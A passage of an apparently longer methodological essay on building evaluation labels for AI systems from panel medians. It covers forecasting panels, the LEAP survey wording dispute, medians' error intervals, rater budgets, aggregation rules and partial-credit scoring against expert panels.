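In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on questions with no observable answer. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next. They then estimated the deaths if the government immediately imposed each of eleven policies, such as a mask mandate, or either of two bundles of policies. Specifying immediate action keeps forecasters from treating a policy as a sign of how bad the epidemic is. A government is more likely to order masks when an epidemic is getting worse, so a forecaster asked only about a future with a mask mandate might predict more deaths than without one, even if she thinks masks save lives.

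Over two weeks, the forecasters worked alone for four days and then shared evidence within their teams. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news, so some agreement was likely even without contact between them. The agreement suggests that another team of this kind would produce similar labels, but not that the labels are right.

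The panel's forecasts of total deaths could be checked against the outcome, and they were far too optimistic, even though the panelists were skilled and had a reason to take care. For 2020, the median forecast was about 285,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and the panel put only a 5% chance on more than 300,000, a figure the country had passed by the end of September. A panel can misjudge the total and still rank the policies well, but errors this large are a reason for caution.

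Later research gives the panel's ranking mixed support. A study of European regions found, as the panel had, that banning large gatherings was among the less effective measures. Several other studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the panel had rated the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the panel considered a stricter order than most American ones, so the comparison is inexact.

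The panel's estimate of a policy's effect depends on whether the median is taken before or after subtracting. The median forecast was 285,000 deaths without a new policy and 270,000 with a $20 billion prize for a vaccine, which suggests that the prize would save 15,000 lives. But the paper's table of median reductions gives zero, apparently because it calculates each person's difference first and then takes the median. If the label should record what the middle forecaster thinks a policy would do, the table's method is the right one, and the form should show each person the difference between their two forecasts so that they can correct it.

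After the tournament, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, while seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average. One reason, given by seven people, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Small departures like these can reinforce a shared error, because each team's members move towards a number they don't fully believe. Asking panelists for both their own belief and a prediction of the other panel's median is safer. The first answer is used for the label and the second for the prize, although the first still relies on the panelist's honesty because it isn't rewarded.

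### Rewarding honest opinions

Reciprocal scoring is a bad fit for opinion labels. A rater who finds a text slanted when most people don't would lose money by saying so, so the evaluator would collect raters' guesses about other people's opinions instead of their own.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, lets a minority view earn a good score. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how common each answer will be. The scoring favours answers that are more common than the panel predicted. Suppose 30% of raters call a text slanted, and the panel's average prediction was 20%. Anyone who chose "slanted" receives ln(0.30 / 0.20), or about 0.41, while those who chose "not slanted" receive ln(0.70 / 0.80), or about −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the split.

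The method relies on people who hold a view tending to expect it to be more common than others do. The average prediction is therefore usually too low for a view that people sincerely hold, which makes honesty the best strategy. The proof assumes a large panel whose members start from the same beliefs and interpret their own opinions in the same way. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. For a short rating task, though, a flat fee and a few attention checks are much easier to explain.

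### A predicted vote share is not a probability

When people are asked to predict a panel's answers, their predictions can also be misreported as the probability of the event itself. In the LEAP survey, experts predicted on average that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, one of three options. In its November 2025 report, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of that scenario.

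*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* uses a volcano example to argue that people's survey answers can differ from the probabilities they believe. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again. An eruption is obvious, so the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. The critique argues that someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%.

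That is correct if people give the most likely figure. But LEAP used squared error, under which the best answer is the average of the possible figures weighted by their probabilities. Someone who gives the volcano a 51% chance should then answer 51%. So a predicted vote share can equal a probability if the future panel will be unanimous and right, and if respondents work out the best answer under the scoring rule.

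AI progress is much less clear-cut than an eruption. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, considers an expert who thinks rapid progress 23% likely and expects the panel to be fallible. Suppose she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid and 20% to choose it if not. Her best answer under squared error is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

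If the survey scored absolute error instead, her best answer would be the median of the possibilities, 20%. Her belief is 23% throughout.

We can't work out an expert's probability from her answer without knowing what she expects of the panel. If she answers 23% and expects those same shares of 90% and 20%, her probability of rapid progress is (23 − 20) / (90 − 20), or about 4%. If she expects 60% and 10%, it is (23 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 26%. Few people do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question took up three and a half pages, and one respondent, a superforecaster, later said that he had misread it. Some of the answers behind the 23% may be probabilities rather than expected shares, and nobody can tell which.

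One of the report's authors, speaking personally, defended the wording as an appeal to the wisdom of crowds. The institute can't objectively score a claim that progress was "rapid", but it can count votes in 2030 and reward the best predictions. Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP and was first author of the reciprocal scoring paper, added that the question separates a person's own views from those of the panel. An expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict how his colleagues will vote. titotal replied that one number can't separate the two. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has an even chance and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random.

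Karger also objected that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted that the mistake concerned one of 18 questions, though an important one. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

titotal's proposed fix is to ask for each thing separately. Panelists would first give their own probability of each scenario, which nobody can score. They would then give the probability that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will agree with them if progress turns out to be rapid. The organisers can score the second answer in 2030, and the third if its condition is met.

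An evaluator who wants a proxy label for the chance of rapid progress should use the median of the first answers. The published 23% is a suitable reference only for an AI system asked to predict LEAP's vote, and the vote itself will replace that figure in 2030.

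## Computing the median and its error

Computing the median only requires sorting the panel's answers and taking the middle one. Estimating how far that median could be from another panel's is harder, and so is determining whether another way of combining the answers would have been better.

### Total distance and bad answers

The median of the eleven slant ratings, 5, has a smaller total distance to the ratings than any other label. That total is 18 points, compared with 21 from 4, 19 from 6, and about 18.4 from the mean, 5.36. If the label moves up from 5, it gets farther from the six ratings at or below 5 and closer to the five above, so the total rises. The total also rises if the label moves down, because it gets farther from seven ratings and closer to four. The total is smallest where neither side has a majority, which is Galton's voting argument in another form. The mean minimises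 the total of the squared distances instead, so a rating four points away counts sixteen times as much as a rating one point away.

Wild answers distort the mean much more than the median. Suppose eleven people forecast a date and one of them types 20400 instead of 2040. The mean rises by about 1,670 years, while the median moves by at most one place in the sorted answers. Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of answers that someone would have to corrupt to move the result as far as they liked. Corrupting one answer is enough for the mean, but the median of eleven answers requires six, because with only five corrupted the middle answer still lies between the lowest and highest uncorrupted ones.

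That guarantee can be weak on a nine-point scale, because the honest ratings may already cover most of the range. If a dishonest group replaces the lowest slant ratings with 9s, one replacement moves the label from 5 to 6, three move it to 7, and five move it to 9.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, measured the damage on panels of three language models that scored chatbot answers. They deliberately corrupted some of the scores and compared the combined result with reference labels. On one benchmark, when each score had a 40% chance of being replaced by a wild value with no upper limit, the mean had a typical error of about 4,951 points. The geometric median, a relative of the ordinary median, had an error of about 9.2, and the ordinary median also held up well. (Even 9.2 is a poor result on a scale from 0 to 4. At that rate, two or three of the three judges are corrupted about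 35% of the time, and no kind of median can then be relied on.)

When the bad scores were zeros, which are still on the scale, the choice of rule made a difference of 0.3 points or less. When they were only noisy, with errors in both directions, the mean did slightly better than either median. Resistance to bad answers therefore matters most for dates, odds and amounts of money, where a single typo can cause an enormous error.

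### How far off the median could be

Imagine drawing panel after panel at random from the same population. The share of each panel that falls below the population's median, m, would vary around one half, with a standard deviation of 1 / (2√n) for n raters. Dividing a share of the panel by the density of answers near the median, f(m), turns it into a distance on the scale, as it did for changes of wording. The standard error of the median is therefore about

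1 / (2√n × f(m)).

For normally distributed answers with standard deviation s, the density at the median is 0.399 / s, and the formula becomes

1.253 × s / √n.

For roughly normal ratings, the standard error of the median is about 1.25s / √n, compared with s / √n for the mean, so a median needs about 157 raters to be as precise as the mean of 100. The eleven slant ratings have a standard deviation of 2.11, which gives their median a standard error of about 0.80. With an expected standard deviation of 2, a 95% interval of ±0.5 points requires about 97 raters.

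An interval for the median can be calculated without assuming that answers are normally distributed, which they often aren't. Each randomly drawn rater is equally likely to fall on either side of the population's median, like a coin toss. The third-lowest of eleven ratings is above the population's median only if at most two raters fall below that median, and the chance of that is (1 + 11 + 55) / 2,048, or about 3.3%. The ninth-lowest is below the population's median equally often. The range from the third to the ninth rating therefore covers the population's median at least 93.5% of the time, and ties can only raise that figure. In the example, this range is 4 to 7, so "no slant" is the best single label, but the population's median could also be "slightly left" or "clearly right".

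The same coin-toss calculation gives an interval for a panel of any size:

| Raters | Ends of the interval, in order | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1st and 3rd | 75% |
| 6 | 1st and 6th | 96.9% |
| 11 | 3rd and 9th | 93.5% |
| 25 | 8th and 18th | 95.7% |
| 101 | 41st and 61st | 95.4% |

Coverage changes in steps, so an evaluator usually can't get exactly 95%. With eleven raters, the next wider interval runs from the second rating to the tenth (3 to 8 in the example) and covers 98.8%. With three raters, as in the medical benchmark, even the range from the lowest rating to the highest misses the population's median up to a quarter of the time.

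The ordered interval also shows when a panel is split. For the 101 people who gave fifty-one 2s and fifty 8s, the normal formula gives a standard error of only 0.37, but the interval runs from 2 to 8.

Neither method works properly if the raters influenced one another, so an interval computed from ratings given after a discussion will be too narrow. Shared errors cause the same problem for a proxy label. Acharya and colleagues give the number of independent judges that a correlated panel is worth when the evaluator averages its scores:

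n / (1 + (n − 1)γ),

where γ is the correlation between two members' errors. If γ is 0.1, eleven people are worth 5.5 independent ones and 101 people are worth 9.2. No panel, however large, is worth more than 1/γ, or ten, and the median has the same ceiling when errors are normal. The language models in their study had correlations of 0.49 to 0.71, so three of them were worth only 1.2 to 1.5 independent judges.

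An opinion label doesn't have this problem if the raters are a random sample of the population and answer alone, because any leaning they share with the population is part of the opinion the evaluator wants to measure.

### An error budget

Recruiting more raters doesn't reduce the error from an unlucky choice of wording, but using several wordings does. Suppose an evaluator writes W versions of a question, gives each to an equal share of n raters, and averages the W medians. If s is the spread among raters and t the spread among the medians that different wordings would produce in the whole population, the variance of the label is about

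1.57 s² / n + t² / W.

The first term is the square of the median's standard error. Splitting the raters among the versions doesn't change it, because each version's median is less precise but the evaluator averages several of them. With s = 2 and t = 0.5, the budget looks like this:

| Raters in total | Wordings | Error from raters | Error from wording | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
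| 400 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

A hundred raters on four wordings of a question give a better label than four hundred on one wording. Writing the three extra wordings takes an afternoon and is cheaper than paying three hundred more raters.

The formula requires an estimate of t. The medians of different versions would differ even if wording had no effect, because different people read each version. With 25 raters per version and s = 2, chance alone gives the version medians a variance of about 0.25. If their observed variance, averaged over many items, is 0.50, the remaining 0.25 is t², so t is 0.5. The average needs many items because a single item with four versions provides too little data to estimate t.

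The error budget covers only wordings that people understand as the same question. Averaging answers about "all tasks" with answers about "all occupations" would give a precise number that answers neither question. The budget also leaves out errors that all the versions share. If all four name the left before the right, any effect of that order stays in the average, as does any bias in how the evaluator recruited the panel.

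### More items or more raters

A benchmark needs labels for many items, but with a fixed number of ratings, using more raters per item means labeling fewer items. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, published by Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. They also say that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the evaluator divides them well. At ten raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover 100 items.

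The recommended balance between items and raters depends on the score. More items are recommended if the evaluator checks whether a system matches the panel's most common answer, and more raters if the system should reproduce the panel's range of opinion.

The numbers come from simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). The team fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, such as toxicity ratings of 107,620 social media comments and safety ratings of the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES. From each distribution they generated answers for a panel, for a model A that behaved exactly like the panel, and for a model B with some added noise. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings at which a statistical test could detect that A was better.

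The table gives that number for two ways of scoring, with the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result. "Accuracy" compares the most common answers. "Total variation" compares the shares choosing each answer, so a panel split 70–30 and a model split 60–40 are 0.1 apart.

| Ratings data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
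|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Accuracy did best with few raters because each simulated model gave as many answers per item as there were raters. With a hundred answers, the noise in model B mostly cancels, so its most common answer is the same as model A's and the score can't distinguish them.

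The right-hand columns are unsafe to copy directly because they leave so few items. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers about eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 per item cover one tweet. So few items can work in a simulation where one model is a noisier copy of the other. But a real system may handle insults well and sarcasm badly, and an evaluator can't discover that from eight comments. Pandita and colleagues say that they didn't explore other patterns of error, and that their laboratory couldn't afford to collect new data to check their results.

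The figure of 1,000 also depends on how different the two models are. The results in the table are for a fairly large amount of added noise. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated numerical ratings and scored models by their average distance from the panel's mean. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, to tell the better model from the worse one. They suggest that up to 100 raters per item could be worthwhile.

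Both sets of simulations treat every rating as coming from a new person, but in practice the same people rate many items, and a strict rater who sees twenty comments shifts twenty labels in the same direction. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by resampling real raters together with the batches of comments they rated. On the toxicity data, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for average distance. On the chatbot data, the best number of raters per item for average distance rose from 40 to 100. An evaluator who plans to reuse raters should therefore treat 1,000 ratings as an optimistic figure.

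*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about extra raters. For a fixed budget, rating each document once produced more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. But the study had only three ratings per item, so it didn't test panels of ten or a hundred. Both findings can be right. In the *Forest vs Tree* simulations of total variation, results got worse as the number of raters rose to ten and improved after that when the models were hardest to tell apart.

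None of this work used medians, but a short calculation shows how the choice plays out for them. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a system's slant ratings lie to the left or right of the panel's on average. Let d be how much the system's true gap from the panel varies between items. With K raters on each of N items, the variance of the average gap is about

(d² + 1.57 s² / K) / N.

Suppose d = 1, s = 2 and the budget is 1,100 ratings. The standard error is 0.13 with 11 raters on each of 100 items and 0.24 with 55 raters on each of 20 items, so using more items is better. The result changes if the score is the average absolute gap, because label errors then inflate the average instead of cancelling out, and adding items doesn't remove that inflation.

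Eleven raters per item is a sensible minimum for a panel median, since it allows an interval that excludes the two most extreme ratings at each end. Any extra money should go to more items if the evaluator will publish only averages over the whole benchmark, and to more raters per item if people will rely on individual labels.

### When another rule is better

The mean is a better choice than the median when the answers have no outliers and their errors are roughly normal, because it is more precise for the same panel. It can also be better when the result should reflect how high or low a minority's answers are. For example, if three of eleven experts predict catastrophic flood damage, the median is the same however high their three estimates are.

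A trimmed mean is a compromise. The evaluator drops a fixed share of the answers from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one rating from each end of the slant example gives 5.33, and dropping two gives 5.29. For large panels with normal answers, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Raters needed to match the mean of 100 | Share of wild answers it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | None |
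| Mean without the top and bottom 10% | 106 | Up to 10% |
| Mean without the top and bottom 25% | 120 | Up to 25% |
| Median | 157 | Just under 50% |

Trimming a tenth of the answers from each end is an easy way to protect the mean against typing errors and careless raters. But the evaluator has to guess the share of bad answers in advance. Acharya and colleagues point out that trimming too little leaves bad answers in, while trimming too much discards good ones. The median doesn't require this guess, and unlike the plain and trimmed means, it doesn't assume that the points on a rating scale are evenly spaced.

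The ranking in the table can reverse when answers are heavy-tailed, with most clustered tightly and a few far away. If the answers follow a Laplace distribution, for example, the mean needs twice as many raters as the median for the same precision.

For probabilities, some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The evaluator converts each probability p into odds of p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. For the three forecasts of 10%, 1% and 0.0001% used earlier, the mean is 3.7%, the median is 1% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.10%. The mean depends almost entirely on the highest forecast, while the geometric mean reflects how many times smaller the lowest one is.

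That helps if the person who wrote 0.0001% had a reason for it, and hurts if they were only expressing disbelief. A single answer of exactly 0%, which several superforecasters gave for extinction, makes the result 0% regardless of the other answers, unless one of them is 100%, which makes the result undefined. An evaluator who uses this rule therefore has to set a minimum answer, such as one in a billion, and that choice can change the label. The rule suits a small panel of practised forecasters who give considered answers about a rare event, but the median is safer for a panel drawn from the general public.

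Other methods give more weight to better raters. The best known is Dawid and Skene's 1979 model. Like the method of Bonagiri and colleagues, it estimates each rater's pattern of mistakes, but then gives each item its most probable category instead of partial credit.

With two categories the weighting is easy to follow. Say one rater is right 90% of the time and says "toxic", while two others are right 60% of the time and say "not toxic". If both answers were equally likely at the start, the odds of "toxic" are

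(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4,

or a probability of 80%, although the majority said the opposite.

The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose the good rater says "toxic", but seven raters, each right 60% of the time, all copy the same person and say "not toxic". The model treats the seven answers as separate evidence that together outweighs the good rater's answer, and puts the probability of "toxic" at about 34%. The copied answers should count as one opinion, which would give 86%.

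The model also estimates each person's reliability largely from how well they agree with the rest, because it has no outside check. The one doctor in eleven who knew about the drug reaction would get a low reliability estimate if she often knew things her colleagues didn't. Questions with known answers are a sounder basis for weights.

In simulations by Bonagiri and colleagues with known true labels, the Dawid–Skene model recovered the labels more accurately than a majority vote or their own partial-credit method. The majority vote became much less accurate when up to 40% of the simulated raters were hostile. Even then, all three methods ranked the systems with accuracy above 98.8%, so a poor method can harm the labels more than the ranking.

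On real ratings, the advantage varied by dataset. In MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, 65 annotators agreed unanimously on only 16.6% of responses. Partial credit gave the most stable rankings on this dataset, followed by Dawid–Skene and then the majority vote. In a collection of abusive conversations where 78.4% of the labels were unanimous, all three methods gave the same ranking. On a small set of medical summaries with few annotators, partial credit was slightly less stable than the other two. Weighting is worth trying for a proxy label when each person has rated many items and the panel often disagrees.

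### Medians that don't add up

Three people forecast which of three parties will win an election that one of them must win:

| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second forecaster | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Third forecaster | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each forecaster's probabilities add up to 1, but the three medians add up to only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance that nobody wins. An AI system whose probabilities add up to 1 can't match this key, and its distances from the three labels will total at least 0.7, however good its forecast. This problem doesn't arise with two outcomes, because the median probability of "no" is always 1 minus the median probability of "yes".

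Multiplying medians causes a similar problem. Suppose three forecasters put the chance that a treaty is signed at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that wages rise if it is signed at 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Both medians are 50%, so multiplying them gives a 25% chance that the treaty is signed and wages rise. But multiplying each forecaster's own two figures gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. As with the vaccine prize, the solution is to do the calculation for each person first and then take the median.

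That doesn't help with the election, where the medians sum to less than 1. To bring the total up to 1, the evaluator has to raise at least one label above its median. At least half of the panel will then think that number too high, so Galton's defence of the median no longer applies to it. The evaluator can correct the total in several ways.

Rescaling divides each median by the sum of the medians, so 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 become one third each. This is simple and preserves the ratios between the medians, but it can overstate the probability of the most likely label. For example, if three forecasters give (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.85, 0.1, 0.05), the medians are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. Rescaling raises the first label's probability to 0.8, although two of the three forecasters gave it 0.6.

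**Using the mean.** The means of coherent forecasts always add up to 1. In the second example they are 0.68, 0.18 and 0.13 after rounding, and the favourite's 0.68 is closer to what most of the forecasters said. But a careless or dishonest forecaster has more influence on the mean than on the median.

**Using the geometric median.** This treats each person's forecast as a single point and finds the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all of them. If xᵢ is one person's forecast and dᵢ is its distance from the result, the formula in *ROPOLL* makes the result

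Σ (xᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ).

The geometric median is a weighted average of the forecasts, with less weight on distant ones, so its probabilities add up to 1, as theirs do. If it falls exactly on someone's forecast, the formula needs a small adjustment, but the total is still 1. Suppose four people answer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a fifth answers (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The geometric median stays at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), while the mean moves to (0.58, 0.2, 0.22). The method needs a computer and is harder to explain to readers. It also works poorly for rare events, because the straight-line distance between 0.1% and 1% is tiny.

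When outcomes have a natural order, such as slow, moderate and rapid progress, the evaluator can take medians of cumulative probabilities. The median probability of "slow" is the label for "slow". Subtracting it from the median probability of "slow or moderate" gives the label for "moderate", and "rapid" gets the rest. The labels are never negative and always add up to 1. If the three election forecasts had been about these scenarios, the two medians would be 0.1 and 0.9, and the labels would be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The middle outcome gets 0.8 because the middle forecaster favoured it. That is reasonable for ordered scenarios but arbitrary for political parties, because listing the parties in a different order would give the 0.8 to a different party.

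An evaluator who scores mutually exclusive outcomes together should use the last method if the outcomes have a natural order. Otherwise, the mean is adequate for a careful panel, and the geometric median is better for a panel that may have given some bad answers. The evaluator should also publish the original medians so that readers can see how much the repair changed them.

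## Scoring an AI system against the median

Suppose an AI system reads the chatbot answer from the earlier example and rates its slant a 4. The eleven raters gave it 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the label is 5. Whether the system has made a mistake depends on the scoring rule:

| System's answer | Distance from the median | Distance outside the band from 4 to 7 | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
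| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The band is the label's interval, from the third rating to the ninth. Partial credit for an answer is the number of raters who chose it divided by the number who chose the most common answer. A 7 and a 9 get the same credit because one rater chose each, although the 9 is twice as far from the median.

### Distance, tolerance bands and ranks

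Absolute distance is the best default because it is in the same units as the scale and is easy to average over items. For rare events, the evaluator can use the distance between logarithms instead, so that answers of 3.8% and 0.038% are equally far from a label of 0.38%.

A tolerance band avoids penalising a system for a gap that might disappear with another panel. But the band is widest when the label is least reliable, so an evaluator could make every system look better by hiring fewer raters. A system that answers 5 to everything may also land inside most of the bands, so the evaluator should publish that system's score next to the others. If the raters also gave the lowest and highest ratings they would accept, a band from the median lowest to the median highest is better.

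Looser scoring rules can raise scores a lot. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared language models with the 2025 St. Gallen panel on early breast cancer. The models agreed with the panel on 54% to 64% of questions when only their first choice counted. Agreement rose to between 77% and 89% when their top two choices counted and the researchers left out yes-or-no questions. Part of that rise is due to chance, because a random guess on a question with three options is right 33% of the time if one answer counts and 67% if two do.

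Rank correlation measures whether a system puts the items in the same order as the panel. Suppose four texts have labels of 2, 4, 5 and 7, and a system rates them 4, 6, 7 and 9. The rank correlation is 1, yet every rating is two points too high and the system rates a neutral text as right-leaning. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Dünki and colleagues) found a similar pattern in models that ranked proposed reporting standards in roughly the experts' order. The models generally rated the items too favourably and could not reliably tell which ones the experts had endorsed. Rank correlation suits cases where the system and the panel may use the scale differently, as with the grant proposals. Otherwise the evaluator should also report the average gap between the system's ratings and the panel's.

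### Partial credit and the script concordance test

Medical schools have used partial credit of this kind for decades. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information. In one case, a 58-year-old woman has attacks of vertigo. The examinee is considering a common inner-ear disorder and then learns that each attack lasts 30 minutes. The examinee rates how this affects the diagnosis on a scale from −2 ("ruled out or almost ruled out") to +2 ("certain or almost certain").

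Experienced clinicians take the same test to set the key. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2013), in *Script concordance testing*, give an example with fifteen of them:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 8/8 = 1 | 5/8 = 0.625 |

The examinee's score is the total credit as a percentage of the maximum. Here the median and the most common answer are both +1, but when they differ, the most common answer earns full credit. Suppose six clinicians choose −1 (the new finding makes the diagnosis less likely), four choose 0 and five choose +1 (more likely). An examinee earns 1 for answering −1, 0.83 for +1, and 0.67 for 0, the median.

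In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) argue that the standard rule puts logical inconsistencies into the key. They also found that studies of the test's reliability had generally ignored the error that comes from using one panel instead of another.

Lineberry and colleagues' most damaging objection is that answers of −2 and +2 earn less credit on average than answers near the middle of the scale. This happens because the scale is limited and test makers prefer questions on which the experts' answers vary around a common choice, tending to drop those with unanimous answers. When Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed an earlier test, they found that someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the examinees who used the scale as intended.

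Defenders of the test note that scores rise with training. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, for example, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4% and 105 students averaged 64.9%. This is some evidence that the test measures clinical skill, but the objection remains because experienced doctors may also be more cautious about extreme answers.

The objection matters for language models. In 2025, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reported results on 750 questions from ten sets of tests. GPT-4o scored highest at 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%), o1-preview (58.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%). The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but scored below senior residents and fully qualified specialists. All four models are now old, but *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, still includes the questions, with partial-credit scoring.

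According to the trade publication ICT&health, McCoy, one of the researchers, thinks advanced models often misjudge uncertainty and read too much into trivial details. A model like that would choose −2 and +2 too often and lose credit. Some of the loss would be deserved, but some could come from the bias against extreme answers. An evaluator can check by scoring a system that always answers 0, and then rescoring each model with every −2 changed to −1 and every +2 to +1. If a model's score rises sharply, its use of the scale explains part of its original result.

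Lubarsky and colleagues recommend panels of at least 15 members for important examinations and warn that reliability may suffer with fewer than 10. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark of emergency-room reasoning, uses three physicians because of the expertise and work required. If all three give different answers, each answer receives full credit.

A simpler form of partial credit gives each answer the share of the panel that chose it, without dividing by the most common answer's share. In the vertigo example, +1 would earn 8/15, or 0.53. A question that divides the panel would then count for less than one on which the panel agrees. For ordered scales, the average distance from every panelist's answer is better still, because it also reflects how far apart the answers are.

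### The noise floor

Suppose a system always gives the whole population's median rating for each item. For an opinion label this is the right answer, but the system will still miss the label on most items, because the panel is only a sample and its median will differ slightly from the population's. The average distance between the system's ratings and the panel's medians is the noise floor.

For roughly normal ratings with a standard deviation of s, the median of n raters has a standard error of about 1.253 × s / √n. The average size of a normal error is 0.798 times its standard deviation. Multiplying the two constants gives 1, so the formula is simply

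noise floor = s / √n.

With a spread of 2 and nine raters, the floor is 2/3, or about 0.67 points. It drops to 0.40 with 25 raters and 0.20 with 100.

The floor also makes systems look more alike than they are. If a system's errors are roughly normal and unrelated to the panel's sampling error, the squares of the two errors add. A system that is typically off by 0.3 points will be √(0.3² + 0.67²), or 0.73, from the labels on average, and one that is off by 0.6 points will be 0.90 away. The second system's errors are twice as large, but its score is only 23% worse. The evaluator can reverse the calculation to estimate a system's own error. For example, an average distance of 1.0 from the labels implies an error of about √(1.0² − 0.67²), or 0.74.

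Correlations have a ceiling for the same reason. If the true medians of the items have a standard deviation of 1, even a perfect system's ratings will correlate at only about 0.77 with the medians of nine raters.

A score well below the noise floor is a warning sign, because even a skilled system can't predict which raters the evaluator happened to draw. The system may have seen the labels in training, or it may have learned the habits of these nine raters because its developers tuned it on their other ratings. For proxy labels, the floor excludes any error the whole panel shares.

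### Comparing the system with people

Evaluators often want to know whether a system does as well as a human rater. Comparing their distances from the panel median unfairly favors the rater, whose own rating is part of that median. With nine raters and a spread of 2, raters are on average about 1.5 points from a median that includes them and about 1.7 points from the median of the other eight. A fair comparison uses the second figure and scores the system against the medians of the same sets of eight.

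*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* makes this kind of comparison, using the mean of the other raters. On one set of long answers to everyday questions, human raters exactly matched that mean 55.4% of the time, while the three main LLM judges matched the human label 65.0% to 71.6% of the time. In the same study, a rule that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68.1%, so a judge could beat the human raters on this dataset without reading the answers.

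Even a fair calculation can lead readers to conclude wrongly that a system has better judgment than a human rater. A system that always gives the population median would be about 0.7 points from the median of eight raters, compared with 1.7 for a typical rater. It predicts the panel better than the rater does, but the rater was giving an honest opinion rather than trying to predict the panel.

Comparing a system with a panel's median can also put the system at a disadvantage. ForecastBench lists the median of 39 superforecasters as a single competitor. Because a median cancels many individual errors, a system could beat nearly all 39 people and still lose to their median.

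Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) also warn, in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, against comparing a system's correlation with the whole panel to one person's correlation with another. With the earlier spreads of 1 between items and 2 between raters, two raters' ratings correlate at only 0.20, but one rater's ratings correlate at about 0.34 with the median of nine others. A system that correlates at 0.30 with that median appears to beat people, although it matches the median less well than one additional rater would.

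Their solution is to ask how many people the system is worth. The evaluator draws small panels from the available raters, combines each panel's answers, and scores the result against a rater who wasn't on the panel. The system faces the same held-out raters. Its rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that does at least as well as the system. For the slant ratings, the calculation gives:

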